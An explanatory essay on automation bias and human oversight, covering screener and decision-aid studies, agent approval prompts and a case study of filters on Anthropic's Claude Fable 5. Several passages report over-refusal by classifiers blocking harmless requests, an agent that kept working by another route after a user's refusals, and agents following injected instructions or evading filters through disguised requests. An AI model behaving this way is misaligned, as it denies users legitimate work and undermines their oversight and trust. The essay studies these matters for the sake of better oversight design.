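The experiment doesn't show how many bombs the screeners missed because the detector stayed silent. No group searched packed bags without a detector, so screeners might have missed some of the 82 per cent anyway.

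By these rates, the screeners who viewed packed bags stopped about 6 of the 16 bombs, while the detector alone flagged 12. Huegli and colleagues recommend a second search of every flagged bag. That rule would have sent six or seven more bombs per 384 images to a second search, along with about 31 more harmless bags. At an airport, almost all the extra searches would be of harmless bags because real bombs are so rare. Screeners would also still have to examine the unmarked images, because the detector misses some bombs.

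### When people plus AI do worse than one of them alone

The screeners' result fits a broader pattern. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. Combining the two lowered performance when the AI was better alone and raised it when the person was.

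A person can improve on a machine's decisions only by overruling the wrong ones. If she is much less accurate than the machine and can't tell when it is wrong, many of her corrections will introduce errors. *Effectiveness of AI-based decision support systems in work environment* (Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield, 2024) reviewed 44 articles on experts using AI and concluded that an expert and an AI together do better than either alone when both perform at similar, high levels. Even then, they presumably need to make different mistakes, or neither could correct the other.

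Even where a machine is more accurate, a firm may have reason to keep a person involved, because these averages count every error equally and the person may catch one serious kind of mistake. But before the firm assumes that human review adds safety, it should compare the person and machine together with the machine alone, as well as with the person alone.

There is less evidence on current language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when they used a state-of-the-art model for diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, assured language may worsen the bias, but found no study that tested this directly. Such a test would need to give people the same wrong advice in both polished and plain language.

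### Training people and showing them failures

Goddard found that training reduced errors of commission in one study but had no effect in another. *Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) describes a flight-simulation study in which people who were taught about automation bias and told to verify the system did better than a control group. Two-person crews were just as prone to the bias as individuals. A firm that requires two signatures on large payments therefore can't assume that the second person will check what the first accepted.

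Training in the task itself may offer more protection. Romeo and Conti report that, among 210 nurses and physicians who assessed wounds with an AI system, those with training in wound care were less likely to agree with its wrong recommendations. The trained staff may have differed in other ways, and such training takes far longer than a warning about automation. A short course on AI might even make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations if it moves them from knowing very little to knowing a moderate amount, although Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone.

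Organisations can also change the procedures around a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by Georgetown University's CSET research centre, compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS combat system. It concludes that organisations can reduce automation bias, but that accidents remain possible, especially when people are under stress.

Showing people a system's failures reduces over-acceptance, but it may also lead them to reject good advice later. In an experiment by Mahsan Nourani and colleagues, people who saw the system's weaknesses first made fewer errors than those who saw its strengths first, but they underestimated what it could do.

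Telling people that a system can make errors takes less effort than showing them examples. Kupfer and colleagues had 93 people select job candidates with an AI dashboard. Those told that the system might be wrong checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and people who checked more thoroughly made better decisions. But in another study, giving 92 radiologists positive or negative information about an AI system made no significant difference to their diagnoses. A warning may prompt people to check without helping them recognise an error, particularly in images as difficult as mammograms.

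Airports keep screeners alert for longer by projecting stored images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The detector would have to leave some of those images unmarked for this to work against errors of omission. The payment gate's owner could similarly plant a few forged invoices and let the gate pass them. This would take staff time, and the firm would need a way to stop the payment if the clerk missed a forgery.

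### Making people accountable

The evidence is mixed on whether holding people responsible for a decision makes them check it. Two studies in Goddard's review found that it did, but a third found that imposing accountability had no effect. In that study, people who already felt accountable made fewer errors, perhaps because they were more conscientious. In Kupfer and colleagues' study, emphasising responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly participants checked the dashboard.

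Accountability clearly has an unreliable effect, though Romeo and Conti go too far in saying it lacks empirical support, given the two positive studies. It also can't give people the time or evidence they need for a proper check. If a firm blames a clerk for every fraud she misses but still expects her to clear 200 invoices a day, she may protect herself by holding up more invoices that are legitimate.

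### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who record their own judgement before seeing the machine's can compare the two. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other methods with 199 people who chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these three methods led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when they were shown an explanation or a measure of the AI's uncertainty. When the suggestions were right, people did about equally well with either approach.

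However, people disliked the extra effort and trusted these versions of the system less. The methods also gave the most help to people who enjoy demanding mental work. A firm might therefore find that its least careful staff benefit least and are the first to ask for the step to be removed.

Other experiments in Romeo and Conti's review suggest that people who decide before seeing an AI's advice can lose the benefit of some good advice. When people judged whether a defendant was guilty, those who saw the AI's assessment first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. But when Federico Cabitza and colleagues tested radiologists and cardiologists, showing the AI's advice first improved diagnostic accuracy, even though it also made doctors more likely to accept its errors. Doctors who decided first sometimes stuck to their initial answer, and could trust the AI too much if it agreed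 with them.

Shiye Cao and colleagues also found that people relied more on the AI when they had less time for their final decision, and trusted themselves more when they had longer to look before seeing its suggestion. The GPs in Goddard's study wrote their own prescriptions first, but still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. Deciding first shows people where they disagree with the advice, but they still need time and knowledge to work out which answer is right.

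For the payment gate, the clerk would have to judge every invoice before seeing whether the gate had passed it. At three minutes each, 200 invoices would take ten hours, which would leave little reason to have a gate. She could instead do this for only the largest payments and a random sample of the rest. Judging every action of an AI agent this way would take even more time.

### What the EU AI Act requires

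The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias by name in *Article 14* (European Commission), which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. A system must be supplied to the organisation that uses it in a form that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output.

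The clause on automation bias is about awareness and sets no limit on how often people may accept wrong output. A provider might try to satisfy it with a paragraph in the manual, but the evidence gives little reason to expect that to work. The airport screeners knew the detector's error rates before they started but still missed most of the bombs it failed to flag.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendment took effect, six days before the original deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives two new dates:

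- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which the National Law Review says include AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery.

Providers that follow the EU's harmonised technical standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

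## Deciding what to tell people about a decision

The EU's AI Act requires providers to help people interpret a system's output, but it doesn't specify which information would do that. Designers tend to call all such information "transparency", but it includes several quite different messages, which have had different results in experiments.

### Five things a gate can show

Suppose the payment gate has just held an invoice. It could show the clerk five things, each of which might affect her trust in the gate or the accuracy of her own decision:

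| What the gate shows | Example | Possible effect on trust | Possible effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it acted | "This payment is on hold." | She can judge the gate by what it does | She can correct a false alarm |
| How accurate it is in general | "Of the last 50 payments held, 9 were fraudulent." | She starts with realistic expectations | She knows how much weight to give a hold |
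| How sure it is this time | "Likelihood of fraud: 60 per cent." | Her trust can vary from case to case | She can spend her time on the doubtful cases |
| Why it decided | "The supplier's bank details changed yesterday." | She can see whether its method suits the case | She can catch an error, if she can check the reason |
| What she can do next | "Phone the supplier, then release or reject." | A false alarm costs her less | She has a way to get better evidence |

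The other four messages depend on the first. If the gate delays a payment without notice, the clerk may blame the bank, and she can't correct a mistake she doesn't know about. The usual argument for hiding a gate is that people trying to get past it learn something from each visible block. Anthropic at first hid one of the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, then reversed that decision.

A general accuracy figure is most useful early on. In the speed-dating experiments, it mattered less once people had seen how the model performed. The clerk also can't use it to identify which holds are wrong. The last three messages can change from one invoice to the next, so they are more likely to help her do so.

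### Telling people what an aid considers

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested two kinds of message with psychology students who steered a simulated ship. Another ship approached from the right, and an aid called Caskade recommended which way to turn. The navigation rule the students had learned was to pass behind the other ship, usually by turning right. Sometimes a left turn was better overall, and Caskade recommended breaking the rule.

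In the first experiment, 72 students each faced 40 scenarios. Caskade recommended a turn in 32 of them and was wrong in four. It scored each turn on how far apart the ships would pass, how little the turn would delay the journey, and whether it followed the navigation rules. The researchers told students beforehand that Caskade used all three criteria. A student who saw it recommend a left turn therefore had reason to think that the recommendation took the rule into account and that there were grounds for an exception.

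The students followed 72 per cent of the correct turn recommendations, compared with 66 per cent in a 2020 study of an earlier version of Caskade. For left turns, the rate rose from 48 to 61 per cent. Pharmer and colleagues conclude that telling people what the aid considers raised compliance and improved performance.

The evidence for this is weak. Every student received the instructions, so the only comparison was with the students of 2020, whose version of Caskade ignored the navigation rules. The change in the aid could explain the result just as well as the instructions. The paper also gives two figures for how often the 2020 students followed left-turn advice, 48 per cent and 63 per cent. If the second is correct, compliance did not rise.

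The claim about performance has a similar problem. Pharmer and colleagues first report that safety improved, then write in their closing discussion that ships passed no further apart than in 2020. Greater compliance should have helped, because students who followed correct advice kept almost twice as far from the other ship as those who rejected it. But students also followed 68 per cent of the wrong recommendations, nearly the same rate as for correct ones, although this was down from 85 per cent in 2020.

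The second experiment had a proper control group. All 56 students learned which factors Caskade used, and half also saw a percentage showing its confidence in each recommendation. The percentage made no significant difference to compliance, safety or trust. Students who saw it followed 75 per cent of the turn recommendations, and the others followed 72 per cent. When the recommendation was wrong, students who saw the percentage followed it 61 per cent of the time, and the others 51 per cent. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the percentage helped students catch errors.

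The percentages themselves may be partly to blame:

| Difficulty of the problem | Confidence shown | Correct recommendations | Recommendations followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

Caskade's confidence figure varied by 15 percentage points at most, while its accuracy varied by 41. The figure was too low on the easy problems and too high on the hard ones, and it never fell below 65 per cent. With only two directions to choose from, a student with no view of her own should follow any recommendation that is more likely to be right than wrong, so the figure never gave her a reason to refuse. The students also followed the advice less often on harder problems, which suggests they may have noticed the difficulty without help. The experiment is therefore better evidence against this display than against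 confidence figures in general.

### Showing the working, or telling people to be careful

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), a University of Western Australia study, tested whether people use advice better when the system tells them their trust is inappropriate. Participants managed uncrewed vehicle missions by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. Each participant used both a more transparent and a less transparent display. Some also received feedback. If their trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the information on the display carefully.

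The more transparent display improved accuracy, speed, workload, trust and ease of use. The feedback didn't improve accuracy or add to the benefit of transparency, probably because the message prompted people to check without making the check any easier. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes an earlier system that used the same idea more successfully. It gave people cues when it detected too much or too little trust, and these improved both trust and team performance. The content of the cues may explain the difference, but confirming that would require testing both kinds on the same task.

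In a related experiment, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time recommended a vehicle for each mission. The basic display showed how heavily the aid weighted each vehicle capability, such as fuel consumption. People made more accurate decisions when they used a fuller display that also showed how the aid had made its calculations.

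In the same experiment, some participants saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When it was less confident, they rejected more of both its wrong and its correct advice, and they were no more accurate overall than people who saw no confidence information. A confidence label can make someone more suspicious of a whole group of decisions, but it doesn't show her which ones are wrong.

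Transparency can improve accuracy without helping people catch more errors. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people accepted 94 per cent of correct advice with a highly transparent display and 88 per cent with a moderately transparent one, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. If an aid is right three times in four, the higher acceptance rate adds 4.5 correct decisions per 100. This helps when people distrust a good gate, but it does nothing about the dangerous cases that the gate gets wrong.

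An explanation can also raise people's trust in an aid without changing how often they follow it. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people who saw an explanation rated their trust in an aid at 5.49 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.03 for those who didn't. Both groups followed the aid about equally often, and they accepted 71 per cent of its wrong recommendations. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an earlier review of five experiments in which greater transparency did not consistently improve performance. It suggests that the effect may depend on the context and the type of information.

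### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Many researchers expected explanations to help people spot errors, because a bad reason should reveal a bad answer. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some people also saw how the model worked, including how much it added to the price for each bathroom.

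In a study of a simple model that predicted apartment prices, people who could see how the model worked were better at guessing its predictions. They were no more likely to follow it, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The model's prediction was far too high for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added $350,000 for each bathroom no matter how few bedrooms there were. People who could see this calculation corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't.

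Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In their last experiment, they showed some participants a note saying the apartment was unusual, and the harm from seeing the model's workings almost disappeared. A payment gate that lists a dozen risk factors could have the same problem. The clerk may understand the gate's decision better if the screen begins with the one unusual fact.

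In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked whether explanations add anything to a confidence figure. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. An AI about as accurate as the participants gave them an answer and a confidence figure. For some participants, it also highlighted the words that had influenced it or, on the logic questions, gave a written argument.

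On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw an explanation 88 per cent. The explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. The logic questions showed the same pattern.

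The exception was book reviews, where explaining the AI's answer made people about 5 per cent more accurate when the AI was wrong. Without the AI's help, people could easily have avoided most of its mistakes on those reviews, so participants may have learned to doubt it. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the evidence for the alternative answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. The confidence label in the vehicle experiment similarly made people doubt the AI without necessarily helping them find the right answer.

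### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed a reason for these disappointing results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of checking it. If following the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking it.

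They tested the idea with 731 people and a simulated AI that picked one of four exits from a maze and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some people saw only the chosen exit. Others also saw the AI's path, either highlighted on the maze or written out as directions such as "left, up, right". Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

Highlighting the path reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted in the hard mazes, where finding the way out alone took much more work, but not in the easy or medium ones. Written directions contained the same information but made no difference at any level, because people still had to trace each step on the maze.

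Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the error easier to see by changing the colour of the path after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but the group is too small to show that nobody would. In another experiment, raising the reward for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also led people to accept fewer wrong answers.

These results support the general principle that an explanation helps people catch errors when it makes checking the answer easy enough to be worthwhile. Suppose one in every 500 actions that an AI agent asks a user to approve would destroy four hours of her work. Checking each request is then worth at most 29 seconds of her time. If she has to open a script and work out what it does, she will often need longer than that, and approving without looking may be reasonable. If the prompt names the files that the agent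 will delete, she can check it in a few seconds.

The principle also explains why the apartment model's workings didn't help. They showed how the model had reached its price, but gave people no quick way to check it. In the vehicle experiments, people could compare the aid's calculations with the facts of the mission. Mazes are an unusually favourable case, because anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall. The reason for holding an invoice may be true but still poor, as when the bank details have changed because the supplier really has changed banks.

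### A test with language models

Language models are a harder test, because they can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared how explanations and sources affected people's use of a model's answers. The explanations gave reasons why an answer was correct, which weren't necessarily the reasons the model produced it.

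As in the earlier work, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on incorrect ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent.

This is what the principle predicts. A source gives the reader something outside the model to compare with the answer, and a contradiction is an error she can see without research. A smooth explanation gives her neither. A gate's equivalent of a source is the record behind its decision. A link to the supplier's letter about its new bank account would probably help the clerk more than a well-written paragraph about payment fraud.

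A more accurate model may not give explanations that are easier to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues in which the verifiability of a model's step-by-step reasoning did not correlate with its accuracy. The paper also points out that earlier studies of overreliance had no formal measure of whether a model's justifications help users tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A company that switches its gate to a more accurate model should therefore test the explanations again.

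### Which likelihood to show

A gate can show any of several figures for how likely it is to be right, and these may differ enormously, as they do for Anthropic's full check.

Na Du, Kevin Huang and Jessie Yang compared such figures in *Not all information is equal* (2020). Sixty people did a simulated surveillance task with an imperfect threat detector. The researchers told them either its overall likelihood of being right, its predictive values, or its hit rate and correct rejection rate (the share of harmless cases in which it raises no alarm). People who knew the overall likelihood or the predictive values used the detector more appropriately and scored higher than those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates. Du and colleagues advise designers not to present hit and correct rejection rates directly.

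People who are told an alarm system's predictive value know how likely an alarm is to be true. To work that out from the hit and correct rejection rates, they would also need the base rate, which they haven't been told.

An overall accuracy figure worked in that experiment, but it would be a bad choice for a gate against rare dangers. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, Anthropic's check is right about 99.6 per cent of the time. Someone who reads that figure will probably believe the next block, although only 17 per cent of blocks are correct. That second percentage, the predictive value, depends on how common the danger is at each customer, so a vendor can't give one figure for all of them. A count from the customer's own records, such as "9 of the last 50 payments held were fraudulent", avoids this problem and is easy to update.

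A gate can use different alarms for different levels of likelihood instead of a number. Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed such likelihood alarms in 1988. Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared them with ordinary two-state alarms in *Supporting attention allocation in multitask environments* (2014). People with likelihood alarms reported more trust, complied more with alarms, and did better at both the alarm task and a simultaneous task. They did best when they could also check the alarms against other information. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots, by contrast, gained nothing overall from a middle level of alert.

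Likelihood alarms are most useful to someone who can't check everything. Suppose the payment gate holds 100 invoices, 25 of them fraudulent, and the clerk has time to check 40. If she picks them at random, she will find about 10 frauds. Now suppose the gate marks 20 invoices as "likely fraud" and the other 80 as "possible fraud", and that 15 of the first group and 10 of the second are fraudulent. If she checks the whole first group and 20 invoices from the second, she will find about 17 or 18 frauds.

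The 60 invoices she has not checked will still contain seven or eight frauds. If she reads "possible" as "probably fine" and pays them all, those frauds will get through partly because of the milder label. The firm would have to hold these payments until someone checks them, or decide openly that the remaining risk is worth taking.

### Rewriting an approval prompt

Many approval prompts show the user only the command the agent wants to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing their access to files. Uninformative approval prompts contributed to the misuse in 31 of the reports. In 80 reports, the user's settings had let the agent act without asking.

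These counts don't measure how often bad prompts cause damage. Most of the reports came from complaints on the software site GitHub, and 83 of the 290 described a weakness without any demonstrated harm. A better prompt might not have changed the user's answer in all 31 cases. But the reports do show that users can't always tell from a command what it will do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, yet approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

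In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user made a harmless request, asking OpenAI's Codex agent to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file called foo, in the folder above the project. Codex asked whether she would like to run a script that checked that the file existed, made the change with an editing command called sed, and then searched the file for the result. One option was to approve the script and have Codex stop asking about that form of sed, which rewrites files in place.

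To judge the request, the user has to read the script, work out which file it changes, and remember what she asked for. The prompt could do that work for her:

> Change "hello" to "replaced" in foo, a file outside your project?
>
> You can undo this. A copy of the original is saved.
>
> You asked: "replace hello with replaced in file ../foo"
>
> Allow once | Allow changes to this file today | Don't allow | Show the command

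The first line gives the effect and notes that the file is outside the project, which is unusual. The second shows how serious a mistake would be. The third lets her compare the effect with her own words. If she had asked only for a summary of the file, the command and its effect would be the same, but it would be obvious that they didn't match her request.

Developers say they already consider these things. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 67 per cent were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task, and 77 per cent checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. The researchers recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone and how. These habits are self-reported, and the researchers did not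 test whether redesigned prompts would change people's decisions.

The prompt also has to stay short, so the command should go behind a button, where an expert can find it. In the same survey, 42 per cent of respondents said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

Each line of the new prompt is useful only if it is true, and some are hard to get right. The agent shouldn't write the description, because an agent that has misunderstood its task, or followed instructions hidden in a web page, could describe a harmful action as a helpful one. For the same reason, the third line quotes the user instead of assuring her that the action matches her request. The promise to undo the change holds only if the software has saved a copy.

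A command's effect is the hardest part to describe, because its text doesn't reliably show which files it will change. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that runs the command first but keeps its changes separate from the real files until the user has reviewed and accepted them. This doesn't work for secrets, because no file system can take back a password that an agent has read and sent elsewhere. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files. Without such support, an honest prompt for "python3 setup.py" would state that the script could change any file the user can change, and that the gate can't predict which.

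The buttons should be worded as carefully as the description. In Codex's prompt, the option to stop asking applied to a command, so it could cover changes to files the user had never considered. The rewritten version limits the permission to one file and one day. Refusals can be just as unclear. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several of Codex's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals. A user who clicks "Don't allow" may object to the command or to any change to the file, so the prompt could let her choose between "find another way" and "leave this file alone".

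## A worked case: the safety filters on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a language model with a safeguard that users couldn't see and filters that the company expected to catch many harmless requests. Anthropic changed the hidden safeguard within two days and loosened the strictest filter in August, so the research on false alarms and opacity can be compared with what happened at a real gate.

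### The filters at launch

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, and gave everyone else Fable 5. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request and the model's output for signs of danger.

If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or suspected distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing one), a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic promised in its launch post to tell users whenever this happened. Developers who used the model through Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal unless they had set up the switch to Opus themselves.

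### The safety margin

Anthropic set the classifiers to flag some requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests the safety margin and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

A wide margin reduces misses, which the cost rule favours when a miss could be catastrophic. It also gives some protection against people who disguise their requests. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for apparent danger, and that harmful requests score at least 80. A disguise that lowers scores by 15 points would bring a harmful request from 85 down to 70. A filter that blocks everything above 75 would let that request through, but one that blocks everything above 50 would still stop it. With the lower threshold,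 the disguise works only for requests that would have scored between 50 and 65, which are harmless.

The drawback is that the filter also blocks honest requests that score between 50 and 80. The cost rule doesn't account for the protection against disguise, because it assumes that nobody is trying to manipulate the gate's input.

### Complaints about false alarms

Anthropic estimated that the filters would trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions. On launch day its head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) that some harmless requests might "end up being blocked initially".

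Complaints began almost at once. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reported one from Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. He said that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly every Claude Code session on his account, even in response to a greeting such as "Hello". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that the question "What is protein?" also triggered a switch on 10 June, although it got a normal answer soon afterwards.

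The classifiers may have flagged the greeting mostly because of other text the model had read. They check everything the model reads, including files, web results and its memory of earlier conversations, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A disease researcher's saved material could easily mention pathogens. If such a mention triggered the flag, a notice that the model had switched would have been of limited use unless it also identified that text.

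Anthropic's 5 per cent is an average over sessions on every subject, so it doesn't contradict these reports. It also includes correct flags, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, collected figures from independent testers that were much higher on some material. An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave the model 120 harmless exam questions.

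| Who measured | Material | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All sessions, early data | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Ten tests of economically useful tasks | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks with checkable results | About 35% |
| Unsigned test | Harmless exam questions in eight subjects | 36% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

In the unsigned test, the filters blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. They blocked 11 of 15 on virology, 9 of 15 on chemistry and 8 of 15 on medicine, but none of the 60 on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. With only 15 questions per subject, chance could explain the gap between high-school biology and virology, but not the gap between biology and philosophy.

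A biology teacher would therefore have learned almost nothing about her own sessions from an average of 5 per cent. She could reasonably have concluded that the filter was useless, while a philosopher with the same subscription might never have seen it.

### What a switch to a weaker model costs

Redirecting a harmless request to a weaker model does less damage than refusing it. Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and 56 per cent when every refusal counted as a failure. So on about 37 per cent of the questions, Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly.

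The loss may be greater on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8 per cent on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6 per cent on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, although some of the tasks in the second group may have been harder.

Users also need to know which model has answered. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so professional testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured. Famulare also described the switch as silent. Anthropic now promises on its help page to show a notice and label the response with the model that wrote it.

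### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a 319-page safety document, described a further safeguard for work on "frontier" language models, the most advanced ones. It covered requests such as how to build the computer systems that train them. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user, by methods such as changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quoted the passage on the day of the release.

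Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the safeguard was meant to enforce that rule. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company expected it to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The original text, quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi), added that this traffic was concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

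Under those figures, a few customers could still have been heavily affected. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1 per cent of organisations, and those organisations used the model as much as the average customer, about 30 per cent of their requests would have received weakened answers. The real share was probably lower, because companies that build AI are likely to use the model more than most customers.

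Anthropic kept the filter secret for the usual reason, which is that people can probe a visible filter to learn where its boundary lies. A visible filter has to withstand that probing, and one way to ensure this is to give it a wide safety margin. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company said it could target a hidden filter more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives".

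This reasoning is plausible, but secrecy also makes false alarms harder to find. A user who gets a weak answer to a harmless question doesn't know there is anything to report. The 0.03 per cent estimate covers all affected traffic, so it doesn't show how much of that traffic was harmless. A determined competitor might also detect the safeguard by comparing Fable 5's answers with another model's, though this would take longer than waiting for a notice.

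### The critics' case

Ready runs a small travel app and had trained some of its AI components himself. He wrote that if Claude gave him bad advice about them, he couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem had no solution, or a hidden restriction had taken effect.

Suppose that 5 per cent of answers are poor for ordinary reasons, and that the safeguard spoils another 0.03 per cent. It would then cause only about one poor answer in 170. At an organisation where it affected 30 per cent of requests, it would cause most of the poor answers. A developer who doesn't know which case applies to him can't decide how much to trust the model, even if Anthropic's average is correct.

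The boundary between the two groups was also unclear. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argued that frontier development is hard to separate from other AI research, including safety research, and that Anthropic's filters had a history of flagging too much.

Some critics objected only to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* on Interconnects that the visible filters could be frustrating but that Anthropic was within its rights to use them. He called the hidden restriction "appalling". In Lee and See's terms, his complaint concerns the system's purpose more than its performance. A user has less reason to trust a tool that sometimes works against her, even if it rarely does so.

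Others objected to the restriction itself, so a notice on the screen would not address their objection. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

### The reversal

Anthropic gave way to criticism late on 10 June, the day after the release, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). It said it would now tell users when a flagged request about frontier development went to Opus 4.8, and give developers using the programming interface a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction, partly because it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their AI chips.

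The company warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* soon reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The work was so good that the commenter would not have noticed without being told.

Complaints can therefore rise after a gate becomes visible, even if its accuracy stays the same, because people can see its mistakes. Anthropic would have needed to test the old and new classifiers on the same requests to find out how much of any increase came from lower accuracy.

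The visible filter's false-alarm rate apparently fell. By September 2026, according to Anthropic's help page, frontier development was among the categories with the lowest false-alarm rates, along with biology and distillation. To disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests in those categories that the filter stops before the model produces any output. This makes the filter more expensive to probe without hiding it, but honest users also pay when it stops their requests by mistake.

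### Suspension, return and the August update

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, and was unrelated to the complaints about false alarms or secrecy.

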